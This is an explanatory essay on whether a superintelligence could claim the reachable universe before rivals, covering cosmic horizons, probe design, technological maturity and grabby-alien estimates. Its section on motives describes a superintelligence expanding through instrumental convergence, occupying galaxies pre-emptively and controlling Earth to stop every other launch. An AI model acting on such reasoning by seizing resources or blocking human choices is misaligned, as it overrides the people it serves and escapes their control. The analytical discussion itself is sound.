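# Whether a superintelligence would settle the reachable universe before its rivals, and whether it would have reason to share it

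## The reachable universe and the question of who settles it

Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a spacecraft that leaves Earth today can reach only a limited set of galaxies, however long it travels and however close it comes to the speed of light. These galaxies make up the reachable universe. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that there are about 20 billion of them. Human crews are unlikely ever to make such journeys, but self-replicating probes might. These are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination and send the copies onward. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, could in principle start this process from the Solar System.

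Whether a superintelligence would take the reachable galaxies before anyone else did depends on physics, on how technology develops and on who else is out there. If it could take them, whether it would have any reason to leave some to others, or to govern them jointly, depends mostly on what it wants and how it ought to choose. Both questions also depend on how much territory there is and how well its parts can communicate.

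### How far a probe could get

The ordinary distance between two remote galaxies grows as space expands. Cosmologists often divide out this growth to get comoving distance, which equals ordinary distance today and stays nearly fixed for any pair of galaxies afterwards. A traveller's progress can then be measured by how many galaxies it can pass. Gravity holds some systems together against the expansion, including the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies.

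In a short time d*t*, light covers an ordinary distance *c*d*t*, which is a comoving distance of *c*d*t*/*a*(*t*), where the scale factor *a*(*t*) is the size of space relative to today. In the standard cosmological model, *a*(*t*) eventually grows exponentially, doubling every 12 billion years. From then on, light covers half as much comoving distance in each doubling period as in the one before. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... has a finite sum, so even light can reach only galaxies within a finite comoving distance.

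Ord puts the total distance that light from the Big Bang will ever cover at 62.9 billion light-years. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, which is the radius of the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. The remaining 16.5 billion light-years are the radius of the reachable universe. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe are still within reach. Astronomers call the edge of the reachable universe the event horizon, and usually think of it as the limit beyond which they will never see what is happening now. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie past it.

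A traveller can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light, because the expansion also carries the traveller away from home, at a speed that increases with distance. The limit of the reachable universe is therefore farther than about 14.4 billion light-years, the distance at which recession exceeds the speed of light and where the limit is often mistakenly placed.

The reachable radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. About three of the 20 billion galaxies within it pass out of reach for good each year, and the reachable volume falls by roughly one part in five billion. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years would put 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, a delay of 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a delay of a billion years about a fifth. After some 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group will be reachable. Ord sees little cause for haste,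 because a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by one part in five billion. A civilisation without rivals could spend a million years on its designs and lose almost nothing, so any reason to hurry would have to be that someone else might arrive first.

All this assumes travel at almost the speed of light. At a steady lower speed, the reachable radius shrinks in proportion to the speed and the volume in proportion to its cube, so a craft travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter. A craft also needs thrust to hold a steady speed, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies around it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that probes that accelerate once and then coast could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at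 half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent. The cube rule would give about 2.5 billion for a steady half of light speed, some twenty times the paper's figure. Coasting accounts for most of the difference, because it halves the distance and so cuts the volume to an eighth. The rest comes from the paper's older, lower count of galaxies.

### Settlements that can never report back

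Even at the speed of light, probes would need 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies and about 60 billion to get to 90 per cent. Because the universe keeps expanding, a probe may be unable to return by the time it arrives. The physicist S. Jay Olson writes in *Capturing the cosmos*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, that with fast probes, seven out of eight settled galaxies could never send a message to the Milky Way.

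The derivation is short, and Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, sets it out as a budget. Call the reachable radius *D*. Anything that takes time uses up part of *D*, namely the comoving distance that light could have covered meanwhile. A probe that travels to a galaxy at distance *R*, at a fraction *v* of light speed, uses up *R*/*v*. Each message that then passes between the new colony and home uses up another *R*. If the budget allows exactly *n* messages, one after the other, then

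*R*/*v* + *nR* = *D*, and so *R* = *vD*/(1 + *vn*).

With no messages, *R* is *vD*, the farthest the probes can get. Dividing *R* for *n* messages by *vD* and cubing the result gives 1/(1 + *vn*)³, the share of the final volume within which *n* messages are possible. For a single message home and a speed near that of light, this is about one eighth. The table applies the formula to several speeds.

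| Speed of expansion (fraction of light speed) | Share of final volume that can never signal home | Share that can signal home and get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 58% |
| 0.26 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 6% |
| close to 1 | 88% | 4% |

A slower civilisation ends up much smaller but better connected. The limit that cosmic expansion places on exchanging messages hardly matters nearby. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 successive messages with NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. The expansion sets no limit within the Local Group.

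Senders in the home galaxy can keep sending instructions to a distant colony until the shrinking reachable radius passes it, but they will never learn whether anyone followed them. Distant colonies can still communicate with their neighbours. Ord expects nearby groups of galaxies to exchange hundreds of round-trip signals before they too lose contact. But a fast-expanding civilisation cannot have a single centre that detects and responds to breaches throughout its territory. For most of that territory, the probes would have to carry any common rules with them from launch.

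### If the acceleration does not last

These results rest on the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density. Reach depends on *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which equals −1 in this model. Ord explains that for any constant value between −1 and −1/3, the acceleration continues and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. Above −1/3, the limit disappears. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and any civilisation would have only a finite time too.

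Recent measurements suggest that dark energy may change over time. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps distances to galaxies and quasars. Its first-year data alone fit the standard cosmological model well, according to *Revisiting cosmic acceleration with DESI BAO* (2025). A preference for changing dark energy appears when researchers combine these data with measurements of supernovae and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) puts the combined evidence at more than three standard deviations, which is suggestive but well short of conclusive.

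The consequences for the far future are much less certain, because predicting them means extending a trend in past data over tens of billions of years. In the model of *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026), the acceleration ends between 27 and 92 billion years from now, depending on the fit, and the universe then expands forever without an event horizon. From similar data, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, and one of their models favours a future in which the universe may collapse.

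Without a horizon, the seven-eighths result would no longer hold, and a patient civilisation could in principle reach any galaxy, though it would probably have rivals for them. Ord observes that in a large enough universe with no limit on travel, any nonzero chance of intelligent life means that every expanding civilisation eventually meets others on all sides. Those rivals would then limit its expansion, as the horizon does in the standard model.

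### Settling, claiming and rivals

To settle a galaxy is to get a probe there, let it multiply, and gain control of the galaxy's usable matter and energy. Nobody has to live there in the ordinary sense. A claim is the control gained by settling first, so a launch or a declaration made on Earth is not yet a claim. Olson's model in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017) assumes that whoever first reaches a point in space owns everything there. His reason is that probes that multiply exponentially can fill a galaxy in less time than a second fleet needs to cross from another one, so latecomers should find the galaxy already taken, and only the occasional galaxy on a border would have two owners. The model also assumes that civilisations neither share nor fight, though real ones might do either.

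A rival is any other agent that could settle galaxies for its own purposes. It need not be hostile or even aware of its competitors.

Factions from Earth are rivals for every galaxy they could reach, because they all start from the same place. Launching first does not secure much. In Olson's example, one group sends probes at 50 per cent of light speed and a competitor later sends probes at 51 per cent. The competitor's trip to the nearest large galaxy is about 100,000 years shorter, so a head start of a decade or a millennium would not change who arrives first. These factions can also bargain with, threaten or fight one another before anything leaves the Solar System, which no alien civilisation can do.

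Alien rivals would start from elsewhere and compete with Earth only for the region that both sides could reach. If both set out now at almost the speed of light, their territories can touch only if their homes are less than 33 billion light-years apart, which is twice the radius of the reachable universe. A sphere of that radius around Earth has eight times the volume of the reachable universe. Civilisations that started earlier could come from farther away. Ord calculates that humanity would have to be alone within 79.4 billion light-years to be certain of never interacting with aliens at all.

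Some aliens will never meet anything from Earth, because they are too distant, too late or too slow. If they expand slowly, two civilisations could see each other's light and still never share a border. Such aliens take nothing that a superintelligence from Earth could have had, so they don't affect who gets there first. They matter to the question of sharing because, on some theories of rational choice, one agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents decide elsewhere, even when no signal passes between them.

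### Why agents with different goals might expand

Settling a distant galaxy brings a net benefit only after millions or billions of years, if at all. The usual explanation for why an agent would do it anyway is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to create happy lives would use a galaxy differently, but each can do more with two galaxies than with one. Agents with different final goals therefore tend to pursue some of the same means, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Olson relies on this idea when he treats expansion as the default behaviour of a superintelligence that nobody has carefully designed to behave otherwise.

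The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better plans for that planet and to fortify it. Olson replies that this motive extends only to colonies close enough to signal home. A colony farther away can send back neither results nor help, so up to seven eighths of the reachable volume would be worthless to such an agent. The agent would not need to settle galaxies that far away for defence either, since an enemy that reached them no sooner than the agent's own probes could not get from there to the home planet.

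Goals that are not tied to a location have no such limit. An agent that values happy lives wherever they occur has reason to settle galaxies that it will never hear from. Expansion could also continue without an overall plan if the colonists of each galaxy had their own reason to settle the next. Olson points out that this kind of expansion would continue even if values drifted over billions of years, because the colonies need not agree on how to use the next galaxy.

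Fear of others could lead an agent to settle the universe even if it has no use for the resources. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a government that wants nothing from other galaxies but sends police probes ahead because it fears that dissidents will escape to them. They extend the reasoning to civilisations that would all prefer an empty universe. Since none can be sure that the others will hold back, and launching takes few resources, each has a motive to go first. Olson makes a similar case about people who object to expansion on principle. They might prevail for a thousand years, but a single escaped probe would undo their work, so the safest way to keep the galaxies untouched would be to occupy them.

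An agent may also have little reason to expand, either because it wants something that a single star can supply or because it cares little about the far future. Ord suggests that a civilisation that set out to fill a barren cosmos might turn to stewardship or conversation if it found life already there. Olson, in the same essay, also thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to expand by accident, since an instruction to stay within a small region of space and time should be much easier to write correctly than one to make everyone happy. But Bostrom's example shows that limiting what a system cares about to one region does not limit where it acts, so the restriction would have to apply to its actions directly.

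Armstrong and Sandberg reply to doubters that the universe would stay unsettled only if everyone able to expand, and everyone able to stop them, shared the wish not to expand. This argument is persuasive for many independent groups or civilisations, but weaker for a single superintelligence that controls Earth and can prevent every other launch, because the outcome then depends on one agent's goals. If that agent chose to stay at home, the galaxies would remain open to any alien civilisation that wanted them and could reach them.

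## Why technology would mature before distant galaxies were settled

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to the Milky Way, is about 2.5 million light-years away, and most reachable galaxies are billions of light-years away. Modern science is about 400 years old. Even if discovering everything useful took a thousand times that long, a civilisation that launched probes today would finish its research about two million years before the first one reached Andromeda. It would then be technologically mature, meaning it would have developed nearly all the useful technology that physics allows.

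Two mature civilisations that met in deep space should be about equally advanced, even if one were a billion years older. The argument built on this idea runs as follows:

1. Useful technology has a ceiling, which the laws of physics set.
2. A superintelligence would come close to the ceiling in a time that is short beside intergalactic journeys, which last millions or billions of years.
3. Waiting to launch costs little, so a civilisation can afford to finish its research first.
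4. Expanding civilisations would therefore have roughly equal technology when they met.
5. A civilisation cannot profitably take territory that an equally advanced one already holds.
6. What divides such civilisations is therefore who claims which territory first.

The claim about taking territory is separate from the claims about maturity, since two equally advanced civilisations could still fight if attacking took fewer resources than defending.

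Olson (2014) gives the clearest published statement of the claim about maturity, in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*. In his model, the most advanced technology arrives suddenly on cosmic timescales, so every civilisation has mastered the laws of physics before it starts to spread. Its strategy does not improve after the first launch, and no more advanced species ever retakes a region it has filled. Olson assumes all this without trying to prove it. He excludes civilisations that give up powerful technologies because of their dangers, reasoning that they could not expand quickly and would end up with an insignificant share of the universe.

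In a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin imagines civilisations with nothing useful left to invent. He infers that a settlement phase of a few million years would largely determine who holds which territory from then on.

The technology that matters most for arriving first is fast travel, and several models give every expanding civilisation the same speed. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) argues that the difficulty of launching a fast spacecraft rises sharply within a narrow range of speeds, so any ambitious civilisation would reach about the same practical limit. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) also uses a common speed but treats it as unknown. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume one speed for all the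 civilisations they call grabby, which expand fast, last long, visibly change the space they settle and stop new civilisations arising there. They also assume that if humanity ever produces a grabby civilisation, it will do so within about ten million years, which is short on a cosmic scale but longer than a fast trip to Andromeda.

### From Mercury to every reachable galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what it would take to send probes to all the galaxies within reach. They used exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform.

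The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. These orbit the Sun and beam energy back to the mines so they can work faster. Growth is exponential because each batch of collectors provides the energy to make a larger one. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that processing the material and putting it in orbit takes five years, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting it, and that half of the planet is usable. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

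The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate satellites that captures much of a star's light. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than enough for mirrors. If the swarm turned a third of the Sun's output into useful power, it would supply about 10²⁶ watts.

Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, would use this power to accelerate the probes, so the probes would need to carry fuel only for slowing down. Carrying fuel for speeding up as well would make them enormously heavier. Each probe would fly directly to its target galaxy, because a distant galaxy is no harder to reach than a near one, except that the trip takes longer and the risk of collision is greater.

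Slowing down is harder, because there is no launcher at the other end to catch the probe. For a braking rocket, the relativistic rocket equation gives

launch mass / arriving mass = exp[(*c*/*u*) artanh(*v*/*c*)],

where *v* is the probe's speed and *u* is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, grows without limit as *v* approaches the speed of light, and the exponential magnifies the growth. With fission rockets, a 30-gram payload needs a 31-tonne probe to stop from half of light speed. To stop from 99 per cent, the probe would have to be heavier than Jupiter. Fusion and antimatter rockets have faster exhausts and so allow higher speeds, but each kind of engine has a fairly sharp practical limit.

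After the probe brakes, its payload, a replicator, lands on a planet or asteroid and copies itself. Its descendants build another Dyson swarm and launch probes to the other stars of that galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators would reach nearly every star. Armstrong and Sandberg chose a replicator mass of 30 grams by comparison with living things, since a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, the mass of the replicator in a design Robert Freitas published in 1980.

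| Braking method | Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Greatest distance (billion light-years) | Galaxies within reach | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Time to launch all, 30-gram replicator | Time to launch all, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5 | 4.0 | 116 million | 35 tonnes | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8 | 7.6 | 762 million | 15 tonnes | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
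| Antimatter rocket | 0.99 | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No main rocket | 0.99 | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 1 kg | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probe masses are for the 30-gram replicator, and the launch times assume that the whole swarm works only on the launches. A probe with no main rocket would rely on cosmic expansion to slow it down, or on something like a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

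The size of the replicator is the most speculative number here, but even the heaviest version could be launched within about 11,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest part of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust particle of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to get through grows exponentially with the density of such particles. They calculate that about 31 probes would be enough for each of the farthest galaxies, and round this up to 40. If the density were ten times higher, the same formula would give hundreds of trillions per galaxy. They accept that reaching anything outside the Local Group would then be problematic.

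If the design works, a civilisation could start launching probes before it reached technological maturity, within a few decades of learning to build self-copying machines. Whether it should wait depends on how much faster later probes could be.

### How fast a mature probe could go

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates the limits for a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy and automate anything that happens in nature. Energy turns out to be a weak constraint. Suppose the civilisation makes a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The kinetic energy of a mass *m* is (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). Setting the energy supplied equal to the energy needed gives γ = 1/*f*, and so

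*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

Burning half of the mass gives 87 per cent of light speed, and burning nine tenths gives 99.5 per cent.

Dust is a more serious obstacle. Sandberg calculates his limit by comparing the energy of an impact with the energy that holds the probe together, about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. A probe could plausibly hit a 2.5-microgram grain in interstellar space. By his formula, a one-kilogram diamond probe could survive this at up to 63 per cent of light speed, and a five-kilogram probe at up to 91 per cent. At 99 per cent, the probe would have to weigh about 21 kilograms, four times as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probe. Shields could help. Dust is much thicker within galaxies than between them, so Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the probes might have to leave from staging points several thousand light-years outside the Milky Way.

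Thin gas also becomes dangerous at these speeds, because every atom hits the probe as high-energy radiation. At 87 per cent of light speed, interstellar gas would deliver 46 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front, more than thirty times the intensity of sunlight at Earth, and at 94 per cent it would deliver 150 kilowatts. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cubic probe would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed. A thin rod of the same length could go faster, because less of it faces forward.

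These limits apply to matter held together by chemical bonds, and Sandberg notes that they would disappear if tougher structures were possible. Even then, a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could never become more than about 1 per cent faster. A civilisation would also not have to settle much of the universe before it could send out probes as fast as physics allows. The solar system could power a launch to many galaxies at 87 per cent of light speed. A launch with a hundred million times as much kinetic energy per probe would need matter from a region with only 464 times the radius, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

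### A thousand years' delay

A probe launched later but faster gets to its target first if the delay is shorter than the travel time it saves. If *L* is the distance in light-years, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two speeds as fractions of light speed, and *d* is the delay in years, Sandberg's condition is

*d* < *L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂).

Suppose a civilisation can launch a probe now at 99 per cent of light speed, or spend a thousand years on research and launch one at 99.1 per cent. The faster probe saves about 1.02 years for every thousand light-years it travels. It would reach Andromeda about 1,500 years before the slower probe, and a galaxy a billion light-years away about a million years before it. The calculation leaves out cosmic expansion, which lengthens the journey and so increases the faster probe's advantage.

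The faster probes could also reach more galaxies. If both kinds of probe held their speed all the way, the faster ones could reach a volume 0.3 per cent larger. The delay would shrink that volume by only about 0.00002 per cent. A civilisation without rivals should therefore take the time to design the fastest probes it can before launching them.

Waiting to launch a faster probe would delay arrival at nearby targets. In this example, the later probe catches up with the early one about 980,000 light-years out, so the early one would arrive first everywhere in the Milky Way. That distance depends heavily on the early probe's speed. The table shows where a probe launched a thousand years later, at 99.1 per cent of light speed, would overtake it.

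| Speed of early probe (fraction of light speed) | Distance at which the later probe overtakes it (light-years) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 4,200 |
| 0.9 | 9,800 |
| 0.98 | 88,000 |
| 0.99 | 980,000 |

Early probes might still be worth sending, because nearby resources could supply more computers, larger experiments and more energy for the next launch. A civilisation that settled a few thousand stars first might finish its research sooner than one that stayed at home until the research was complete. A civilisation can settle nearby stars with slow probes while it designs fast ones for distant galaxies.

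Sandberg shows how settling nearby stars first could decide a race even if neither side's technology improved. In his example, one group spends most of a solar system's resources on a direct flight to a target 200 light-years away, travels at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A second group can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would need about 360 years, but if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for the long flight, it can arrive after 214 years. This works only if it gathers resources for between 7 and 40 years, because a shorter period yields too little to catch up and a longer one leaves the first group too far ahead. Sandberg points out that the first group could have avoided losing by claiming the nearby stars itself.

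Probes can also get farther by stopping to gather fuel and accelerate again, because cosmic expansion slows them as they coast. A probe launched at half of light speed can get 86 per cent farther if it does this every billion years. The gain is much smaller for probes already very close to light speed.

### When a faction would not wait

A superintelligence that controls every launch from Earth can compare these options calmly, but several competing groups might not. Sandberg reasons that groups with equal access to technology might all wait for it to mature, but that the group with the most resources would then win, since it could send the same probes to the same places faster. Weaker groups would expect this, which would give them a motive to launch early and in secret.

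The table suggests that they would gain little in distant galaxies. A faction that launched at half of light speed would lose everything beyond about a thousand light-years to a competitor that waited a thousand years. Even at 99.99 per cent of light speed, a probe could in principle lose a race over a billion light-years to one launched almost 100,000 years later. But the faction would hold the nearest stars, and from there it might obstruct later launches or prepare a faster one of its own. So the premise that little is lost by waiting is much safer for a single planner than for rivals who share a home. Rivals may also waste resources in the race.

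Competition with aliens is a much weaker reason to launch early. A thousand-year delay could move the eventual border with them by at most about a thousand light-years, a small part of one galaxy.

Colonies could also have advanced technology even if their probes were launched hastily, because radio or laser signals travel faster than the probes and could carry newer designs to them. A message sent a thousand years after a probe left at 99 per cent of light speed would catch up with it about 99,000 years after the message was sent. If the target were a billion light-years away, any design completed and sent within ten million years of the launch could arrive before the probe did. The probe would need a receiver and a way to tell genuine updates from forged ones, and it would have to stop and refuel before it could use a better engine. But its descendants could build everything else to the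 latest design, so two civilisations that met at that distance could be technological equals even if one or both had launched in a hurry.

### Whether technology has a ceiling

Physics limits several things that matter for settling galaxies. Nothing travels faster than light, as far as anyone knows, and a kilogram of matter contains a fixed amount of energy. Information storage seems to have practical limits too. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a diamond that stores one bit in each atom, which is about the densest memory they can reasonably imagine. One gram of it would hold about twenty times their cited figure for all the data in the human world.

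Mathematics, art and software might go on improving forever, even with limits on speed, energy and memory. The maturity argument is compatible with this, provided the later inventions don't help anyone reach or conquer a galaxy. They could do little for travel, because a probe at 99 per cent of light speed can go only about 1 per cent faster. They might matter more in war, since better strategy or deception could give one side an advantage even if both had the same weapons.

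A limit on technology is also different from a limit on size. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed that civilisations have no inherent limit on the scale of their activities. The website Centauri Dreams (2017) argues that they would still face an external, natural limit, because a civilisation that has used all the resources it can get will stagnate. Olson sees this as a reason to expand, because a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology on its home world can increase its capabilities only by getting more matter and energy.

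New physics could overturn this argument. Olson and Sandberg rule out travel faster than light, as does Millidge (2025) in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay on war between mature galaxies. Millidge accepts that the essay's conclusions may not hold if wormholes, time travel or unlimited energy turn out to be possible. A civilisation that discovered faster-than-light travel after everyone else had finished settling could overtake every probe already launched. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a discovery, so the argument is best read as conditional on the known limits holding.

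Many unexpected discoveries would still leave civilisations technologically equal. Olson assumes, for example, that civilisations will never control most of the dark matter, which barely interacts with ordinary matter. If they all eventually learned to use it, galaxies would be worth more, but the civilisations would still be equals. They would become unequal if some made an important discovery that others never did. This could happen if the discovery required an experiment using the energy of a million galaxies, because only civilisations with enough territory could perform it.

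The ceiling on technology might also be too low for any civilisation to settle other star systems. The Space.com article *Why haven't we found intelligent alien civilizations?* reports such an argument from the researcher Gelis-Filho. He draws on the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's view that societies become fragile as each further layer of complexity brings smaller returns. Advanced space technology depends on an expensive existing infrastructure, and Gelis-Filho suggests that these diminishing returns limit every technological society in the universe. His evidence comes from human societies, whose members have to be fed, trained and persuaded to cooperate, and it is unclear how much of it applies to automated factories run by a superintelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a low ceiling would have to stop every technology that any species might invent. If such a ceiling exists, civilisations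 may well be equally advanced, but they will never compete for distant galaxies.

### How long maturity might take

Olson's case for rapid technological progress relies on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in intelligence makes the next one come sooner. He notes that his conclusion would also hold if technology followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then leveling off.

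The argument holds even if technology matures quite slowly. Suppose the gap between what a civilisation can do and what physics allows halves every 10,000 years. After a million years it will have halved a hundred times, and no rival could gain anything noticeable from being older. If the gap halves only every 100 million years, a civilisation 100 million years old still has half of it left, while one ten times as old has closed 99.9 per cent. Civilisations of different ages would then meet with very different technology, and the argument would fail.

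Research would therefore have to be extraordinarily slow to undermine the argument. Measurements of how much present AI systems speed up research are little help in judging this, because they cover gains over months or years. Armstrong and Sandberg expected self-copying machines and artificial intelligence to become available over the next few thousand years, and even that pace would be fast enough.

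Some knowledge may be slow to acquire however clever the researchers are. An engineer can test a rocket in an afternoon, but cannot directly show that a machine will work after a billion years in space. Shorter, harsher tests could reveal many faults, though perhaps not those that take millions of years to develop. Every civilisation would face this problem, and one that could not solve it might send more probes or choose routes with more stops.

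The equality also applies only to civilisations that have had time to mature. If alien probes reached a planet during its first few thousand years of industry, its inhabitants would be hopelessly outclassed. If this vulnerable period lasts 10,000 years and the probes could arrive at any time within a billion years, the chance that they arrive during it is one in 100,000. Wiblin thinks humanity is vulnerable now because it lives on one planet whose orbit a distant enemy could predict. But he thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely, because none has come in the past billion years.

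## How many rival civilisations there may be, and when they would arrive

Nobody has seen another expanding civilisation, so estimates of how many could compete for distant galaxies rely on indirect evidence. The main evidence is how long life on Earth took to produce people, how early in cosmic history this happened, and how empty the sky looks. The estimates range from hundreds of thousands of civilisations sharing the reachable universe to none besides our own.

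### Hard steps in the history of life

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligent life took about half of the Sun's lifetime to appear on Earth. As Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reconstruct his argument in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to how long stars burn. If evolution usually needed much less time than the Sun's lifetime, people should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it usually needed about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that it usually needs far longer. Most planets would then never produce intelligent observers, and the few that did would tend to produce them late.

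Carter explained this with hard steps, which are changes that intelligent life requires and that would take, on average, much longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose evolution must complete *n* of them in order, with average waiting times *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, on a planet that is habitable for a time *T*. The chance of completing them all is approximately

*P* ≈ *T*ⁿ/(*n*! *a*₁*a*₂...*a*ₙ).

If a civilisation takes six hard steps to emerge, a planet that is habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce one. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous. Hanson and colleagues explain that any one cell is very unlikely to acquire them all in a lifetime, but a human body has about 30 trillion cells, so one of them may.

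On planets that complete every hard step, each step takes about the same time on average, however difficult it is, because a planet that took the usual time over any of them would have run out of time. If a planet is habitable for a time *T* and there are *n* hard steps, the average is *T*/(*n* + 1), and the time left over has the same average. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate the number of hard steps on Earth, which they expect to be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four hard steps, while life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve. They use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

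### Why people seem to have arrived early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but most of its opportunities for life may still lie ahead. Roughly 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest red dwarfs last about two thousand times as long. If a civilisation takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet habitable for ten times as long as Earth has a million times Earth's chance of producing one. If such planets suit life, most civilisations should arise in the distant future.

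Hanson and colleagues estimate that, with six hard steps, humanity would be among the earliest 11 per cent of civilisations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets last for over a trillion years, and small stars are as suitable as large ones, humanity would be among the earliest 1 per cent.

They explain this by proposing a deadline. Grabby civilisations stop new ones from arising in the space they settle, so if they fill the universe soon, most planets around long-lived stars will never produce civilisations of their own. Humanity's arrival date would then be fairly typical. The main competing explanation is that planets around red dwarfs are bad places for life, since those warm enough for liquid water would orbit so close that flares could strike them and one side might always face the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that life could take very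 different routes from the one it took on Earth, such as evolving on ocean worlds, where these conditions matter less.

### Fitting the grabby model

In Hanson and colleagues' model, the chance that a grabby civilisation has begun in a given galaxy-sized region by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)ⁿ, unless another one has already settled the region. They estimate the exponent *n* from the number of hard steps. The power law is only a rough fit for regions that contain many different planets, and the fit is worst if humanity is one of the first civilisations.

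The constant *k* sets how soon grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. The method does not require humanity to become grabby. They compare it to judging a planet's gravity, without jumping, by how high you feel you could jump.

Hanson and colleagues infer the remaining parameter, the speed of expansion, from the empty sky. If civilisations expand at half of light speed, probes would have arrived from only an eighth of those whose light has had time to reach us, and we should be able to see the other seven eighths. At 90 per cent of light speed, probes from 73 per cent would already be here. People could not have evolved in a region that grabby civilisations had already taken, so an empty sky is much less surprising if expansion is fast. Hanson and colleagues assume that astronomers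 would have noticed settled regions, which would usually look far larger than the full moon. They conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half of light speed.

They then simulate the model by scattering up to 100 million possible starting points through space and time. The program discards any starting point that an earlier civilisation would already have reached, and the rest become civilisations that expand until they meet.

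In the simulations, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each eventually holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and one from Earth would meet its first neighbour in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The middle half of waiting times runs from 490 million to 2.2 billion years with an exponent of 6 and expansion at half of light speed, and from 190 to 880 million years with an exponent of 12 and expansion at three quarters of light speed. In both cases, a civilisation would have ample time to finish its research before it met another.

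A lone civilisation would get far more galaxies than one with rivals. Hanson and colleagues count about 70 million galaxies, mostly dwarfs, in a cube 3.26 billion light-years across. At that density, the reachable universe would contain about 38 billion galaxies, nearly twice Ord's count. A civilisation limited to 100,000 of them would hold one in 380,000, and a civilisation with 30 million would hold about one in 1,300. These figures are for expansion at light speed. Slower expansion would shrink a civilisation's territory and the volume it could settle alone by the same factor, so its share would not change.

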